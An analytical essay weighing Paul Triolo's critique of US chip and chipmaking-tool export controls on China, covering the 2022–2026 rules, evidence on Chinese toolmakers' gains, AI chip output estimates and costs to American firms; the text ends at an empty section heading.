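# Paul Triolo's critique of sweeping US chip export controls on China

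## Paul Triolo and the export controls he criticises

Paul Triolo is a technology policy analyst in Washington and a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a firm that advises companies on politics and regulation. He has persistently criticised the export controls that the United States has placed on chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China since October 2022. Export controls are rules that forbid the sale of certain goods, software or services abroad, or require a licence for it. Triolo accepts export controls in principle, but he argues that these reach too far, and that they have done the United States considerable harm while helping the Chinese chip industry that Washington meant to hold back.

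### Career and possible interests

Triolo has a degree in electrical engineering and began his career at a semiconductor testing firm in Silicon Valley, according to his official biography, DGA Group's *Paul Triolo*. He then spent more than 25 years in senior US government posts, following China's rise as a technology power. He led the drafting of several national estimates (formal assessments for policymakers) on Chinese science and technology, according to SEMI's *Paul Triolo*, a profile from the chip industry's trade association. After leaving government, he founded and ran the geo-technology practice at Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy. His clients there included pension funds, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds, according to a longer biography, ISIG's *Paul Triolo*.

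He has also held think-tank posts as a technology adviser to the Paulson Institute, a senior associate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and an honorary senior fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. According to the 21st Century China Center's *Paul Triolo*, he has discussed export controls and semiconductors, among other subjects, in "Track 2" dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from two countries.

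Triolo's employer has clients in the industry he writes about. An author's note, The Wire China's *Paul Triolo*, lists semiconductor firms, consumer electronics companies and firms in the AI supply chain, and ISIG notes that Triolo himself leads the work for several AI clients. Neither source names the clients. The law generally lets consultancies keep their client lists private. Kim and Bruggeman (2021), in *Watchdogs concerned about some Biden appointees' opaque consulting work*, explained that consultancies such as Albright Stonebridge guide companies through federal policy without lobbying directly, so they don't have to register their clients as lobbyists do. Clients' names tend to become public only when a consultant takes public office, and even then confidentiality agreements can keep some secret.

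Some of the firm's clients would presumably gain from looser controls. But no published biography ties Triolo to a particular chip designer or toolmaker, and his AI clients may not all want the same thing, since AI developers disagree about the controls. Anthropic, for example, supports them. Triolo's possible interest in looser controls is a reason to check his evidence carefully, though his critics' evidence deserves the same care.

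His position hardened over time. In an early op-ed for The China Project, written a week after a new round of chip controls, he said it was "not yet clear how Beijing will respond", as quoted in Albright Stonebridge Group's *Paul Triolo for The China Project on U.S.-China tensions*. By February 2024 he was calling the outcome the "technology equivalent of de-dollarization", according to Ansgar Baums in the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024). He was comparing it to countries moving their trade out of dollars to reduce Washington's hold over them. Papers on how China's chip industry was responding followed in late 2024 and 2026. The fullest statement of his case is *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay he wrote for the Center for China Analysis in early 2026.

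### The rules, from October 2022 to April 2026

A fab is a chip factory, and a node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Nodes are named in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a more advanced process. Fabs use chipmaking tools to deposit, etch, clean and inspect the layers of a chip. Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, are among the hardest tools to replace. The older generation uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the newer one uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells EUV machines. The leading American toolmakers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. US policy on the chips themselves focuses on GPUs, the processors most used to train and run AI models, and on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed data quickly to those processors.

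The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. On 7 October 2022 it issued two sets of rules, which it summarised in the press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rules required exporters to have a licence to send high-performance chips and certain chipmaking tools to China. They also required American citizens and companies to have one to help certain Chinese fabs develop or produce chips.

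BIS also imposed end-use controls, which depend on what a factory makes and not on what the exported item is. An ordinary spare part may need a licence if the fab at the other end makes chips beyond a set threshold. BIS set three of these thresholds:

- for logic chips, the kind that compute, 16 or 14 nm and below, where the chip uses "non-planar" transistors;
- for DRAM, a computer's working memory, a half-pitch (a measure of how tightly the circuit lines sit) of 18 nm or less;
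- for NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, 128 layers or more.

Fabs under Chinese ownership faced a "presumption of denial", while BIS would judge the Chinese plants of multinationals case by case.

Two further instruments extend these rules. The Entity List names organisations that no one may sell controlled goods to without a licence. The Foreign Direct Product Rule applies US controls to foreign-made goods if their makers used US technology. Without this rule, the US would have little control over GPUs, because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them for American designers such as Nvidia. In October 2022 BIS widened the rule to cover more foreign-made goods bound for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

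BIS said it imposed the controls to restrict China's ability "to both purchase and manufacture certain high-end chips used in military applications". It said China used such chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses.

Nvidia soon got its A100 and H100 GPUs below the October 2022 limit by slowing the rate at which they exchange data with other chips, and went on selling to China, as Baums recounts for the Stimson Center. On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped data exchange as a test. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a chip needs a licence if it exceeds either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", which relates performance to the chip's area. The same package covered more types of chipmaking tool,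 added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all, to the Entity List, and required a licence for sales of restricted chips anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. Nvidia then designed the H20, an even weaker GPU. In 2025 Washington blocked the H20 and later allowed it, and that December President Trump approved the full-strength H200.

The largest package came on 2 December 2024. It covered 24 types of chipmaking tool, three types of software and, for the first time, HBM. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including toolmakers, fabs and investment companies. Two new versions of the Foreign Direct Product Rule extended the controls to foreign-made tools. Any amount of American circuitry in a tool they cover gives BIS jurisdiction over it.

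The stated purpose of the controls had also grown. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gave two objectives. They were to slow Chinese work on "advanced AI that has the potential to change the future of warfare" and to impair "the PRC's development of an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". The second objective matters for judging Triolo's critique because, if the controls have sped up the development of a Chinese chip industry, they have failed by a standard that BIS set for itself.

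In April 2026 the Trump administration went further. The Commerce Department sent letters telling several toolmakers, reportedly including Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, to stop certain shipments to two facilities of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. These "is-informed" letters impose a licence requirement on named companies immediately, without a new rule. *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, a Reuters report in The Standard that relied on unnamed sources, identified the sites as Fab 6 in Shanghai and 8a, which was apparently still under construction. Fab 6's operator describes it as a 28/22 nm plant, well short of the 2022 threshold. But US officials believed that both sites might make China's most sophisticated chips, and Reuters had reported in March that Huali, Hua Hong's contract chipmaking arm, was preparing a 7 nm process at Fab 6. Until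 then, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was the only Chinese company that could manufacture at 7 nm.

Supporters of the controls thought the letters too narrow. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called them overdue but said they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. In *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wanted Washington to raise the possibility of using the Foreign Direct Product Rule against Dutch and Japanese toolmakers if their governments would not close the gaps themselves.

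### The yard that was never small

Triolo calls the policy behind these rules the "Sullivan Doctrine", after Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. In a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rules, Sullivan dropped what he called the "sliding scale", under which the United States had tried to "stay only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. He said that for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of ..." (quoted in JD Supra, *Export Controls on Chips to China*). He combined this aim of an absolute lead with a promise of restraint, "small yard, high fence", which meant guarding a few critical technologies very strictly and leaving other trade alone. He was still defending the slogan in October 2024, when he said at the Brookings Institution, "The yard is small, and we're not looking to expand it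 needlessly" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The package with 140 new Entity List names followed less than six weeks later, and BIS presented it as an example of the same strategy.

Triolo's first objection is that the yard was never small. Part of his evidence is the September 2022 speech in which Sullivan called leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean technology "a national security imperative" (quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*). Triolo infers that the doctrine covered whole supply chains, including wind turbines, batteries and medicines. This stretches the point, because Sullivan was talking about fields in which the United States should lead, and a government can pursue leadership with subsidies and research as well as with export bans. The BIS packages of 2022, 2023 and 2024 deal with chips, supercomputers and the means of making chips. Triolo also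 counts more than a thousand Chinese firms added to the Entity List since 2022, but the 2023 and 2024 packages account for only 153 additions, so most of his total comes from other listings.

Triolo's case is stronger on the chip industry itself, where his best evidence is the thresholds. In October 2022, he writes, no one in the industry thought of 16/14 nm as advanced, because the leading manufacturers were already at 7 and 5 nm. He makes the same complaint about the limits for DRAM and NAND. The thresholds have also stayed the same while the technology has advanced. As leading products become ordinary, a fixed threshold covers more of the market every year, even when BIS writes no new rule.

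One reply to this starts from the wording of the logic threshold. At 16/14 nm, BIS controlled only chips with non-planar transistors, and it named two designs, FinFET and GAAFET. In the older planar transistor, current runs through a flat channel, and the gate that switches it on and off lies on top. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides, which reduces leakage and allows much smaller transistors. In a GAAFET, the gate surrounds the channel completely. Manufacturers generally switched to FinFETs at about 16/14 nm, and modern AI processors use them. On this reading, the threshold marks the step a Chinese fab has to master before it can make AI chips at all, and has little to do with what counted as cutting-edge in 2022.

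SMIC's progress by then both supports and weakens the reply. In July 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights reported that SMIC had produced 7 nm chips with tools designed for 14 nm and above, as Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher related in ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022). If 14 nm tools can make 7 nm chips, a ban that began at 7 nm would have let the necessary machines through, so the less advanced threshold looks sensible. BIS evidently worried about this route, because in December 2024 it also restricted software that lets less advanced machines produce advanced chips. But SMIC was already well past the threshold when BIS set it. The threshold could therefore limit how many such chips China made and how fast it improved on them, but it came too late to keep China from acquiring the transistor design.

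The argument from transistor design does not justify the memory thresholds. DRAM has a separate link to AI because HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips, although BIS did not control HBM itself until 2024. NAND is used mainly for storage, so its threshold is the hardest of the three to justify by a link to AI. Triolo reports that Japan and South Korea, which have large memory or toolmaking industries, never agreed that memory should be subject to end-use controls.

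The Hua Hong letters show why export controls are hard to keep narrow, even for officials who want to. A plant that its owner describes as 28/22 nm may be preparing to make 7 nm chips, and the same tools can often be used for both. Officials can wait for proof, by which time the machines are in place, or restrict the plant on suspicion and accept that they will block some harmless sales. Triolo attributes most of the controls' breadth to loose definitions, but some of it comes from this overlap in the technology.

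### The argument in four premises

Breadth is only the first part of Triolo's case. The whole of it runs as follows:

1. The controls are too broad. They cover long stretches of the chip supply chain, and products that the industry no longer regards as advanced.
2. They speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, because a Chinese fab that cannot buy American tools becomes a customer and a testing ground for Chinese toolmakers.
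3. They cost the United States heavily, in sales and research budgets at American firms and in Chinese retaliation, above all the licensing of rare earth exports since April 2025.
4. No one has shown a security gain that outweighs these costs. Triolo says that the government did no cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 rules, and that former officials still cannot say what the controls have slowed.

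The conclusion depends most on the fourth premise. A supporter of the controls could grant the first three and still think the controls are justified if advanced computing is going to decide future wars. McGuire comes close to this position in *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, which describes the controls on chips and tools as among the most powerful instruments the United States has in its competition with China. Triolo answers that the burden of proof is on the government, which should be able to point to the benefit if it imposes costs on this scale.

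Triolo accepts export controls on a narrow range of frontier hardware, provided that the range shifts as the frontier advances. This is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan gave up in 2022.

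## The claim that the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Chipmakers have good reason to avoid unproven tools. A fab makes chips in hundreds of steps, and one unreliable machine can lower the yield, the share of chips that work. But toolmakers need their machines to spend time in a busy fab to make them reliable. Triolo argues that this problem kept Chinese toolmakers small before October 2022. The leading Chinese fabs bought the best foreign equipment, as their competitors abroad did, and had little reason to let local suppliers test and improve their machines on the fabs' production lines.

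He thinks the controls broke this pattern. He developed the argument in three articles in the journal American Affairs: *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* (February 2024), *The Evolution of China’s Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* (November 2024), and *Innovation under Pressure* (2026).

### How Chinese toolmakers gained from the loss of American ones

The October 2022 rules forced Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to pull their American staff out of SMIC and the two main Chinese memory makers, YMTC (NAND flash) and CXMT (DRAM). The Chinese chipmakers then needed someone else to maintain their machines and supply new ones. Much of the work went to the Chinese toolmakers Naura, which makes etching, deposition and cleaning tools, and AMEC, which specialises in etching. Their engineers could then see how the tools performed in daily production and correct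 faults. Triolo says this took them "beyond the copying stage into an iterating stage". He expects the skills to spread from memory to logic chips, which are somewhat harder to make.

In *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei* (2026), a podcast interview with Grace Shao, Triolo said Chinese toolmakers also benefited by learning from the American machines still in the fabs, which they and Japanese toolmakers got access to after the Americans left.

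YMTC is his clearest case. The end-use controls and its addition to the Entity List cut it off from American equipment and servicing in late 2022, and it laid off thousands of people in January 2023. It then began a series of projects to replace American tools, the first code-named Wudang Mountain, and worked especially closely with Naura. By February 2026, Triolo wrote, YMTC had an entirely domestic line for advanced NAND, and its third fab would reportedly use only Chinese tools. In November, however, Li (2026) reported in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that the company was aiming for 70 per cent and that advanced NAND still depended on foreign equipment. CXMT kept buying American tools until January 2025, when Washington tightened the rules on DRAM and HBM.

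Triolo also cites the number of etch chambers the toolmakers have installed. In these sealed vessels, a plasma (an electrically charged gas) cuts patterns into the wafer. Naura reports 3,000. AMEC had more than 4,000 of one type and 1,025 of another at the end of 2024. Both firms have plenty of production experience, but Triolo gives no comparable count for 2022, so it's unclear how much of it they gained after the controls.

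Beijing has also pushed for self-sufficiency. According to Triolo, officials began telling chipmakers in late 2025, probably not in writing, that at least half the tools in new production capacity should be Chinese. They typically reject proposals that fall short but make exceptions where tools are scarce. The guidance applies mainly to memory and to logic above 28 nm, and gives advanced production more leeway.

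This doesn't fit the mechanism neatly. A fab making older logic chips can generally still buy foreign tools, so here Beijing, rather than Washington, is closing off that option. Triolo's explanation is that Chinese companies fear what Washington may restrict next. In *China's Semiconductor Industry Advances despite U.S. Export Controls*, a short piece for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he wrote that Chinese chip companies would all prefer to remain part of the global industry but were hedging against further restrictions. He now predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will be able to run with half its tools made in China, even without government support.

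### The Huawei and SMIC groups

Two groups of companies compete for engineers and state money. One centres on SMIC and the established toolmakers. Its main state backer is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which the industry ministry oversees. The fund's third phase has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), but it has paid this out slowly since a series of corruption scandals.

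The other group, led by Huawei, includes the toolmaker SiCarrier, the chipmaker Pengxinwei (PXW) and new fabs in Shenzhen and Dongguan. Its backers are the Shenzhen government, the national planning agency (the NDRC) and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees chip policy. The NDRC also controls a venture fund, launched in late 2025, that is meant to raise up to 1 trillion yuan ($144 billion) for chips, AI and other technologies.

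The groups overlap, since SMIC makes Huawei's chips and is testing a lithography machine from a company half-owned by SiCarrier. They also resent each other. Huawei poaches engineers, and the government has pressed SMIC to give Huawei most of its advanced capacity.

Triolo is cautious about the publicity around Huawei and describes SiCarrier's strength as mainly symbolic and strategic so far. He cites a widely quoted target of 70 per cent self-sufficiency by 2028, with the help of some 2,000 companies, and thinks it attainable in some areas. But he says in a note that the target comes from an unofficial summary of a meeting and that the official press never confirmed it.

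### Triolo's forecasts since 2024

| Subject | February 2024 | November 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's limit with DUV lithography | 7 nm, perhaps 5 nm | 5 nm | 7 nm, with limited 5 nm output |
| Production lines with Chinese tools | 28 nm in 2024; SMIC apparently aiming for 14 nm by the end of that year | No date | Chinese immersion DUV machines in mass production by mid-to-late 2027 |
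| HBM from CXMT | No forecast | Nowhere near anything beyond HBM2E, an early generation | Mostly HBM2 and HBM2E in 2026, with a little of the newer HBM3 |
| Volume production with Chinese EUV | Some success in 2027–30 | By 2027 | Limited volumes in 2027, at best |

Triolo has been most accurate about SMIC. DUV light is too coarse to print the finest features of a 7 nm chip in one exposure, so SMIC uses multi-patterning, which repeats exposure, deposition and etching to fit more lines into the same space. Every extra step takes time and can introduce defects, so he expected the method to reach its limit at about 5 nm. In the 2026 interview he still put the limit at seven and "maybe five". A trade publication had reported in December 2025 that SMIC was making 5 nm-class chips in volume, but Triolo knew of no clear teardown of a Chinese product that confirmed it.

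Triolo was too optimistic about lithography machines. In early 2024 he thought that SMEE, China's main lithography company, had probably built a workable 28 nm immersion machine, which sharpens the image by putting water between the lens and the wafer, and that it was already being tested in an all-Chinese production line. Two years later he conceded that SMEE had missed its target of late 2022 by roughly three years. Its first machine reached SMIC in the summer of 2025. Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that Chinese toolmakers gained market share in 2025 in deposition, etching, cleaning and ion implantation, while lithography remained one of their weakest segments.

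The expected date for Chinese EUV production has slipped too. In November 2024 Triolo wrote that trial production could start in 2026 and volume production by 2027, though he urged caution. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese prototype could generate EUV light but not yet make chips, and suggested that a working machine would not arrive before 2030. Besides a light source, which fires lasers at tin, the machine needs extremely precise mirrors that stay clean, and the fab needs nearly flawless masks (the templates for the circuit) and suitable light-sensitive coatings.

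Triolo now treats 2027 as the best case. Of his three scenarios for 2029–30, the one he finds most consistent with Huawei's current plans has no EUV machine ready for production by 2030. In June, Bresnick (2026) wrote in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that China had still not reduced its dependence on foreign firms for advanced lithography. Nothing public suggests that trial production has begun, though the project is so secret that the lack of news proves little.

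His HBM forecast is harder to judge. In the mid-2026 interview, he said CXMT was increasing production and that the controls hampered memory chips less than logic chips. He had warned earlier that outsiders tend to overestimate Chinese output because they count DRAM wafers and forget how many finished stacks fail. Huawei has been using up HBM2E it bought from South Korean suppliers.

Triolo also predicted that China would probably not break away from Nvidia in 2026. That was right at least until June, when Bresnick found Chinese companies still relying on American-designed chips for their most demanding AI work. Triolo said in the interview that if the test is whether the controls reduced China's ability to make GPUs as good as Nvidia's, "of course it worked". His claim of faster self-sufficiency is therefore mostly about the tool industry and what its progress will allow later. A fab with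 many Chinese etching machines can still make fewer good AI chips than it would with one foreign EUV machine.

### How many AI chips could China make?

*Innovation under Pressure* includes an estimate of 3 million AI chips a year, but the arithmetic behind it is confusing. SMIC's two most advanced fabs, both in Shanghai, can each process about 35,000 wafers a month. Triolo thinks total advanced capacity could approach 100,000 wafers by the end of 2026, with some help from Hua Hong and Huawei. He then uses the analyst TP Huang's assumption that 100,000 wafers with 30 good chips on each would give 3 million AI chips a year. He calls this an upper bound.

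But the capacity figure is monthly. At 100,000 wafers a month, China would process 1.2 million a year, and 30 good chips on each would make 36 million. The estimate of 3 million is right only if AI chips get 100,000 wafers a year, about a twelfth of the total. Huang may well have meant that, but then 3 million is not an upper bound. Triolo himself says the number could be much higher if SMIC used all its advanced tools for AI.

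The yield is also in doubt. Later in the same article, Triolo reports that SMIC gets only "single digits" of good Ascend chips, Huawei's AI processors, from a wafer that holds about sixty. The yield is therefore at most about 15 per cent.

| Wafers a year used for AI chips | 30 good chips per wafer | 9 good chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 million | 0.9 million |
| 1.2 million (all advanced capacity) | 36 million | 10.8 million |

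Nobody outside the industry seems to know what share of the wafers goes to AI. The same fabs also make Huawei's phone and server processors, and Huawei competes for capacity with GPU start-ups such as Biren and Moore Threads and with internet companies such as Alibaba. Triolo heard in China that SMIC had cut the wafers it had promised one start-up after a bigger company offered more money.

Bresnick provides a rough check, citing a report that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. At nine good chips per wafer, that would take about 83,000 wafers, or 7 per cent of a year's output at 100,000 a month. At thirty per wafer, it would take only 25,000. Both wafer counts would double if each processor combined two chips in one package. The reported output is therefore consistent with either a poor yield or a small allocation of wafers. It leaves out Huawei's older chips and every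 other designer, so it doesn't establish the national total. Triolo's yield figures have also changed. In November 2024 he put the Ascend yield at about 40 per cent, which would be 24 good chips out of 60, and output at roughly a million a year. Newer designs may be harder to make, but he doesn't explain the difference.

### Beijing's drive for self-reliance before 2022

Where Chinese toolmakers have advanced quickly, the controls may not be the reason. Many supporters of the controls say China was always going to pursue self-reliance. Triolo calls this erroneous, at least for chips, because Chinese fabs had kept buying foreign tools.

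Gregory Allen, who directs the AI centre at CSIS, counters that China was pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from late 2024, he cites a 2006 science plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology and a 2015 roadmap for the industrial strategy Made in China 2025. Under the roadmap, Chinese firms were to supply 30 per cent of the equipment for 20–14 nm chips and build immersion DUV machines by 2025, then build EUV machines by 2030. Triolo replies that the roadmap was a side study with "wildly unrealistic" goals, and that chip companies largely ignored it.

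In CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, Allen says the decisive moment came in April 2018, when the United States barred ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications firm, from buying American chips because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran. ZTE stopped production and was close to bankruptcy when President Trump stepped in. Xi Jinping began speaking of self-reliance, Beijing added $35 billion to the Big Fund in 2019, and a 2020 directive required local governments to do everything in their power for the industry. One senior US official told Allen that "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven" even before the October 2022 controls.

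Allen's evidence about YMTC is the most awkward for Triolo, because YMTC is Triolo's best example of a company that the 2022 rules pushed towards Chinese tools. In 2019, when no significant US controls applied to YMTC, the company and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work full-time on removing American technology.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Allen writes mostly about what Beijing wanted and Triolo about what the fabs bought. The ZTE ban was also an export control, so Allen's history supports the idea that cutting China off makes it look for substitutes. But he places much of that effect in 2018, which leaves less to attribute to the October 2022 rules. Allen accepts that the controls increased China's desire for its own tools, but he points out that they also took away the American parts and experts that Chinese toolmakers had been using.

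### Separating the controls from the earlier policy

Allen's figures show no obvious jump after October 2022. In 2023 Chinese firms supplied 9.6 per cent of the tools bought in China, by value, or 15 per cent on another estimate. Research spending at eight large Chinese toolmakers had risen sharply since 2015, but its growth slowed somewhat after 2021. Allen suggests that Beijing's enthusiasm may already have been near its maximum, while the new rules made foreign help harder to get. Alternatively, Chinese fabs may have been stockpiling foreign tools ahead of further controls, which left less demand for domestic ones. He says the data can't settle the question. The data also leave out SMEE and Huawei's toolmakers, and growth rates tend to fall as companies get bigger.

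Newer figures show a clear rise. The Chinese trade outlet 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026) reported findings by the research firm MIR that the Chinese share of spending on front-end tools, which make the circuits on the wafer, rose from 10 per cent in 2021 to 21 per cent in 2025. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, put the 2025 share at 35 per cent, up from about 25 per cent a year earlier. Much of the gap between the two 2025 figures comes from measuring spending in one case and installed equipment in the other. The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, put the Chinese share at 23 per cent by sales and 35 per cent by installation.

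US controls aren't the only possible cause of this rise. 이 also mentions a worldwide shortage of tools, and Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, points to the AI boom. Low prices may have helped too. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, found that nine of ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by 13.9 to 49.1 per cent in the first half of 2026, mostly without a matching rise in gross margins.

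Comparing parts of the industry that the controls hit to different degrees would be more telling. In etching, where Lam Research is a leading supplier, the Chinese share rose from 10 to 37 per cent, according to MIR. In cleaning, where Japanese firms are strong, it rose only from 23 to 30 per cent. One would expect this difference if the loss of American suppliers mattered. But the Chinese share of packaging and testing tools, which were never the main target of the controls, also nearly doubled, from 19 to 36 per cent. That looks more like a general trend, although Tavenner found that China lost market share in every major category of those tools in 2025.

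The best test would compare companies by when they lost access to American tools. YMTC lost it in late 2022 and CXMT in January 2025. If the controls were the main cause, YMTC's purchases of Chinese tools should have jumped about two years before CXMT's, and fabs that could still buy American tools should have lagged behind both. Neither Triolo nor Allen has purchase records that would show this. From the evidence so far, I think the controls sped up a switch to Chinese etching and deposition tools that was already under way, at fabs that lost their American suppliers. I see no sign of a similar effect in lithography.

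Triolo argues that relaxing the controls on tools is now the only way Washington can hold back China's toolmakers. Allen thinks no change in US policy would persuade Beijing to give up on self-sufficiency, and Bresnick thinks strict controls would now add little to its determination. Triolo's own account makes his remedy doubtful, because even if American tools came back, Naura and AMEC would keep what they have learned and Beijing could keep its 50 per cent target.

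## The claim that the controls hurt American firms and provoke retaliation

Triolo argues that the controls seriously harm the United States in two ways. The first is that American firms lose business. Applied Materials and Lam Research, for example, lost a large customer when YMTC turned to Naura for its tools. The second is that China retaliates by requiring licenses to export rare earths, which American carmakers and weapons makers depend on.

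### How toolmakers could lose their lead

In August 2024 Triolo called US toolmakers "the biggest losers" from the controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *American Toolmakers Viewed as 'Biggest Losers' in US-China Chip War*. Dutch and Japanese firms faced lighter rules, so Japanese as well as Chinese toolmakers took over business that the Americans had to give up. Lower profits leave the Americans less to spend on research, and the rivals that grew in China can later compete with them elsewhere. He said some American toolmakers expect to be out of the Chinese market within ten years. By 2026 he was writing that the controls would "cripple" American companies in this field.

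The controls could be hurting American toolmakers even though their share prices are high. The AI boom has raised demand for chipmaking tools everywhere, and a company can be worth a record amount but still less than it would be with free access to China. The decline Triolo describes is also slow. But investors try to account for future profits, so they evidently don't expect the industry to be crippled soon.

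In *Securing Technological Leadership*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of controls on American suppliers' share prices when BIS put one of their Chinese customers on the Entity List or on either of two similar lists. They examined 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers, and compared each supplier's share price, from ten days before the announcement to twenty days after, with the prediction of a standard stock-market model. The shares fell 2.5 per cent below the prediction, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total.

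The economists also compared the suppliers' accounts with those of similar firms that exported to China but had no listed customers. The affected suppliers lost revenue, profits and staff relative to the others. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared those customers would pass goods on to listed firms. They did not make up the loss with new customers at home or in allied countries in the three years after the controls.

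Triolo cites this as one of the few independent studies of the question, though the economists thank him, among others, for his comments. It supports the first half of his argument better than the second, because capital spending at the affected firms did not fall significantly. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, concludes from this that the controls hurt short-term profits more than long-term investment. The sample also covers many industries besides toolmaking. Because the share-price data end in 2022, the results mostly reflect the listing of individual companies, such as Huawei, and not the controls on whole classes of fab that Triolo criticises.

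### Did foreign rivals take the business?

In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) studied monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies. To separate the effect of the controls from China's overall demand for chipmaking tools, they compared exports before and after each round of controls, exports to China with exports to other countries, and restricted products with other chip industry products. Combining the three comparisons removes the effect of any change that applied equally to all Chinese purchases or to all sales of a given product.

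After the controls, other countries' exports of restricted types of tool to China were 66 per cent higher than these comparisons would predict, or about $11.45 billion a year more. The effect took about eight months to build up and was much larger after the 2023 round than after the 2022 one.

| Exporter | Estimated change in tool exports to China |
|---|---|
| European Union | +139% |
| Singapore | +94% |
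| Japan | +65% |
| Taiwan | −38% |
| United States | No significant change |

When the economists allowed more fully for shifts in Chinese demand, the overall increase shrank to about 37 per cent but remained significant.

Much of this increase did not displace American sales. The EU's largest toolmaker, ASML, sells lithography machines, which Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA do not make. Chinese fabs were also stockpiling. According to McGuire, they bought 90 of ASML's DUV machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Japan's increase matters more, because Tokyo Electron competes with all three American firms. Singapore's increase is ambiguous because customs data show where a machine was shipped from, not who made it, and American toolmakers have factories there.

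*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a November 2024 CSIS study by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, called the shift away from American suppliers "design-out". Chinese chipmakers replace American tools with Chinese, Japanese or European ones because they no longer trust American firms to be able to deliver. The study recommended limiting further unilateral controls and offering allies incentives to adopt joint ones.

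Triolo calls this study excellent but does not mention that Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, another American equipment company, helped pay for it. Applied Materials would gain directly from the policy the study recommends, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

### Why sales to China are still so high

American toolmakers have continued to sell a great deal to China. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party obtained figures from the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and from ASML and Tokyo Electron, for its October 2025 report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*. The five firms earned $38 billion in China in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022 and 39 per cent of their worldwide revenue. McGuire puts the American firms' share at more than $20 billion. They still earned nearly $19 billion there in fiscal 2025, and their annual reports show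 that all three spent more on research than in fiscal 2022. So the fall in research spending that Triolo predicts has not happened yet, although their budgets might have grown faster without the controls.

Most of these sales are legal because the strictest rules apply only to certain tools and fabs. The committee found that SMIC's Beijing company, YMTC and three other restricted chipmakers were each among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. But BIS did not list the other three until December 2024, so American firms could supply them freely for most of that time.

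High sales now don't rule out a loss of market share later. Chinese fabs have been expanding quickly and buying ahead of the next round of controls, so American firms could sell more even as their share shrank. The US share of China's tool imports did fall in 2023 and 2024, according to the Joint Research Centre's data. A fab that wants to replace its American suppliers may also need their machines for years while it tests Chinese ones. The committee sees the same sales as a sign of dependence and argues that China would buy elsewhere if it could.

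Orders from fabs that are free to buy from anyone might settle this, though total revenue can't. If a fab making older chips buys a Chinese etching machine when it could have bought one from Lam Research, that suggests a lasting loss, unless Beijing's 50 per cent target forced the choice. If the fab keeps buying from Lam, the damage is probably limited to sales to customers that the controls cut off. If American sales fell much further than Tokyo Electron's in the same types of tool once the stockpiling ended, the controls would be a likely cause. The decline from more than $20 billion to nearly $19 billion is too small to draw a conclusion from.

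### McGuire's case for wider controls

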